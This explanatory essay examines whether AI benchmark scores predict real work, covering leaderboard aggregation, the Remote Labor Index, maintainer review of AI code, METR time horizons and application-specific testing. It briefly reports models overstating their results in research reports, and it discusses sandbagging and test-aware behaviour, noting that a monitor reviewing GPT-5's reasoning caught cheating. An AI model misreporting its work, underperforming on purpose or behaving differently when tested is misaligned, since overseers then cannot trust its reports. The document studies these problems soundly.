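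The ranking of language models varies from test to test. Hardt attributes much of this to preparation, because only some developers train their models on material that resembles a particular test. In 2025 Hardt and colleagues gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings then agreed much more closely, and a single dimension accounted for almost all the variation in scores.

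Giving models extra training to even out their preparation is a good way to compare how much they can learn, and the results support the idea that uneven preparation hides a common ranking of models across tests. The comparison is less relevant to people who use a model without further training. If one developer has prepared its model for legal questions and another has not, a lawyer will benefit from using the prepared model, but the extra training removes that difference from the comparison.

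Top positions are also less stable than rankings as a whole, so rankings are more reliable for drawing up a shortlist than for identifying the best model. Hardy and colleagues recalculated the Open LLM Leaderboard using only the general factor, after adjusting for differences such as who had submitted each model. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

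Another problem is that combining the rankings from several tests by majority vote may not produce a consistent overall ranking. Suppose that three tests rank three models as A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. Two of the three tests put A ahead of B, two put B ahead of C, and two put C ahead of A, so the majority vote cannot put the models in order.

Averaging the ranks avoids circular rankings, but the winner can then depend on whether an irrelevant model is included. Suppose three tests rank the models A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B has the best average rank, at 1.6, and A has 1.8. If C's developer withdraws it, A's average becomes 1.4 and B's stays at 1.6, so A wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

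The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options avoids all such problems. Any rule that always produces a consistent order, respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must copy one of the rankings. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging scores instead of ranks, but the result then depends on the weights and units, as it did for the music school's two models.

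The problem is mild when one general factor dominates, because the tests rank models in mostly the same order and almost any rule gives the same overall ranking. It becomes serious when the tests measure different things. Guanhua Zhang and Hardt reported in 2024 that the more the rankings differed between a suite's tests, the more easily small changes, such as adding an irrelevant model, altered the overall ranking.

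## Do test scores predict performance on real work?

Correlations between tests show whether models that do well on one test also do well on another, but most people who pay for a model want it to do work. A software firm wants bug fixes it can add to its product, and a music school wants to reschedule lessons without upsetting parents. Test scores are useful to them only if models with higher scores also do this work better.

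### What would count as a prediction

In a real prediction, the tester records the scores and writes down what they imply before looking at how the models did on work that the test's makers did not design. The order matters because someone who already knows which models turned out well can easily find tests on which those models score highly.

Checking whether a test predicts performance on real work requires several models. With three models, a test that predicts nothing will still rank them correctly one time in six, but with five, only one time in 120. The test should also predict better than the models' release dates do, since newer models are usually better at almost everything.

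A test that ranks models correctly is enough for choosing between them, but a firm deciding whether it still needs to hire someone also has to know how much work the model will get done. The best studies so far meet some of these conditions, but none meets them all.

### Paid freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed. The researchers, mainly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 experienced freelancers, bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, and added a few dozen projects from other sources. The work includes architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and had a median price of $200.

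The agent receives the client's brief and any necessary files, and must return finished work. Three people compare that work with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the majority finds the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues considered detailed marking schemes but found that a design could meet every listed requirement and still look unprofessional.

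In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and interactive charts. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 out of about $144,000, or 1.2% of the total value.

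| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The rise is too large to be due to chance. With 240 projects, the Wilson intervals are about 1% to 5% for the first score and 35% to 48% for the last.

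Better software around the models probably explains part of the increase. For the July results, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the second was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center found that this improved results, but it did not report how the 2025 models would have done with the same help. Customers can use the same software, so the new scores are still the relevant ones for deciding what to buy, but they are less suitable for measuring how much the models themselves improved.

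The judges' 94% agreement in 2025 is also weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because nearly all the work was bad. Two judges who each rejected a random 97% of the projects would agree about as often. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex, so a score of 41.3% may depend more on the judges' taste than a score of 2.5% did.

A score of 41.3% also does not mean that the model could do 41.3% of freelance work, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results, such as improving a website's search ranking. Those requirements are part of what makes freelance work difficult. The judges also had to imagine a reasonable client, because no real client received the agents' work.

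### What other tests showed at the time

The 2.5% result was much lower than ordinary tests in October 2025 would have led people to expect. The best models had solved about three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 had answered 97% of the generated music theory questions correctly in text notation. Mazeika and colleagues note that models were close to human experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks such as writing and web research.

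By November 2026, SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful test, and the best models were right on nearly every attempt at Humanity's First Exam. Over the 13 months to that date, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold. Scores on the conventional tests had not predicted how little freelance work the 2025 models could complete or how quickly this would change.

Tests of professional work can also give conflicting results. In June 2026, AI judges rated the leading model on GDPval-AA far above human experts. A month later, human judges accepted only 15.8% of the best agent's freelance projects. The tasks and judges differ, so neither result shows that the other is wrong. But anyone who claims that models "outperform professionals" needs to specify which tasks the models did and who judged the work.

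Even the ranking of models on a test doesn't always hold on real work. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 83% to 63% on the measure that requires 16 correct answers in a row. But in Anthropic's table, both score about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work. The exam result would have misled a reader choosing between them for such work.

The Center for AI Safety came close to a proper test of prediction when it tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent's standards until the agent accepted about 3% of the work by four older models, matching the human judges, and then used the same standards on two new models. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, whereas people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. Its ranking of the models still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. The agent was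 therefore useful for ranking models, but it overestimated how much of the new models' work was acceptable by a factor of two or three.

In one bathroom design, for example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A judge has to open the model in the right program to notice this, and current agents are still weak at using such programs.

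### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Software projects provide another check, because the people who maintain a project decide which changes to accept. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

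The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% became 50% of the human level. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or did not solve the problem, while others worked but ignored the project's conventions.

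METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after getting comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the result is mainly evidence about the test, whose automatic checks set a much lower standard than maintainers apply.

FrontierCode, launched by the coding company Cognition in June 2026, is an attempt to build this higher standard into the test itself. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as measuring whether a maintainer would merge a change, that is, add it to the project. An agent works alone on a real problem from an open-source project. Graders then use hidden tests and a list of criteria written by maintainers (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). The criteria cover whether the change works, whether it damages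 anything else, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions.

Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%. This score is better evidence of useful code than a similar score on SWE-bench Verified would be, but it is still a prediction of what maintainers would do. Given METR's 68%, even good human changes may not reach 100%. Cognition could test the prediction by submitting a sample of the changes to willing projects and counting how many they accept.

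### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

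P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a 27-hour task but an 80% chance on a task of just under seven hours. The horizon says nothing about how long the model itself works, which may be only minutes.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year.

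These figures come mostly from software tasks with answers that METR can check. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the earlier set, in which only 31 of 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Long tasks are scarce partly because of their cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

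The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

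In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily with length beyond that. A tenfold increase in task length from three minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

Outside software, how long a task takes a person may be unrelated to whether a model can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. A 27-hour horizon is therefore a poor guide to which freelance projects a model can complete.

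### Work that is hard to score

Kinniment and colleagues also tested tasks without checkable answers and found that models were improving on those too. However, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with improvement, because a model's designs can get better before they are good enough to use.

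Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently invented and that neither model had seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

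*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, gave agents two research questions whose answers human researchers had found but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Both studies covered too few problems to establish how often models fail at research, but they do show that a model can write and run the code for an experiment without being good at choosing experiments or interpreting the results.

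In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This works best when a program can recognise success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have sped up similarly on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

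The Remote Labor Index is evidence against a strong version of this argument. No program can decide whether a client would accept an animation, yet success on its freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. But a freelance project comes with a clear brief, while a researcher often has to work out what the problem is. The gap may therefore depend as much on how well specified the task is as on whether a program can mark the answer.

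Data from inside AI companies also points to a large gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures on internal work from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). He calculated that, for tasks models complete 80% of the time, horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizons on METR's scale were extrapolated from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Employees may also give models impossible or badly described tasks, which a test maker would remove. But those failures matter to a manager who wants to know how much work the model will finish, because employees will keep assigning such tasks.

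### Experienced developers with and without AI

These studies all measure what models do alone, but many people use them as assistants. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

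In one study, developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Leading models at the time could solve around half of SWE-bench Verified, so someone reading those scores would probably have expected a speedup too.

The trial measured 2025 tools used by developers who had worked on the same projects for years, and its results do not describe today's models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers a redesign of the study. Developers had started running agents on several tasks at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Many also no longer wanted to work without AI, so they held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR thought AI now probably made developers faster, but considered its new data too unreliable to estimate by how much.

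In November 2026 METR examined internal data from Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. This suggests that AI is now very useful to the people who build it. However, outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic had METR remove most of the strongest evidence from the published report.

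### Why tests and work come apart

Measuring a task by how long it takes someone new to the code can make a model look more useful than it is. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* notes that METR's human testers were experts in their fields but new to the particular code. Suppose a repair takes a newcomer five hours and the program's author one hour. A model that completes it gets credit for a five-hour task but saves the author an hour at most.

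Long jobs also give a model more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 1% risk of an undetected mistake, a job of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. Tests often reduce this problem by letting the agent start again from a clean copy. METR's original study listed 16 kinds of "messiness" in real tasks, such as irreversible mistakes and unclear signs of success, and found that they hindered models more than people. But models were improving at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

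Other differences make tests understate what a model can do. A maintainer who rejects a change for its style could explain the convention in one sentence and get an acceptable version a minute later, but METR's study counted the first version as a failure. Testers may also put too little effort into drawing out a model's abilities. The critic in the Remote Labor Index improved the work without any change to the model, just as better software raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A score from a quick, low-effort test setup is therefore closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than to an upper bound.

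A model that recognises a test might raise its score by taking more care than it would with a real customer, or do badly on purpose if a high score would lead to restrictions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5. METR had another AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but the review also caught many cases of cheating. This check works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use would provide better evidence.

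### Testing the application itself

An organisation that needs a model for one job can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing models on that job. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes how EPAM, a software services company, built small working versions of three applications for this purpose: a program that moves databases from one system to another, a chatbot that answers from company documents, and an agent that handles support requests. Each has its own test data and scoring method and can run with any model.

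The results show why the details of an application matter. Rewriting a prompt improved the chatbot's recognition of what users wanted by 4.6 percentage points in one installation, lowered it by 3.4 points in another and made no difference in a third. In the database application, the team ran 216 converted pieces of code against the original database and could confirm that only 108 were correct, fewer than the system had reported as successful. Some of the other 108 may also have been correct, but a company would have to check them before relying on them.

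Grynets and colleagues also test their own scoring methods. They run a "null agent" that does nothing, and if it scores well, they repair the scoring before testing any models. This check would have exposed the airline tasks in τ-bench that an idle agent could pass. When they had an AI judge mark the same database conversions twice, its verdicts differed on 16.2% of them, even at zero temperature. With such a judge, a difference of a few points between two models would be weak evidence that one is better.

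Testing models on a specific job also has limits. Some of EPAM's comparisons rest on a single run, and the results apply only to EPAM's own applications. Teams have to build a new test for each job and repeat it when the model, the prompt or the job changes. Grynets and colleagues therefore expect teams to shortlist models from general leaderboards first.

The music school's trial, in which a receptionist corrects replies drafted by models, could also show which scores to trust. The school would first record five models' scores on a general index and on its own 200 items. It would not tell the receptionist which model wrote each draft. If either set of scores ranked the models in the same order as the trial did, the school might be able to skip the trial when the next model comes out.
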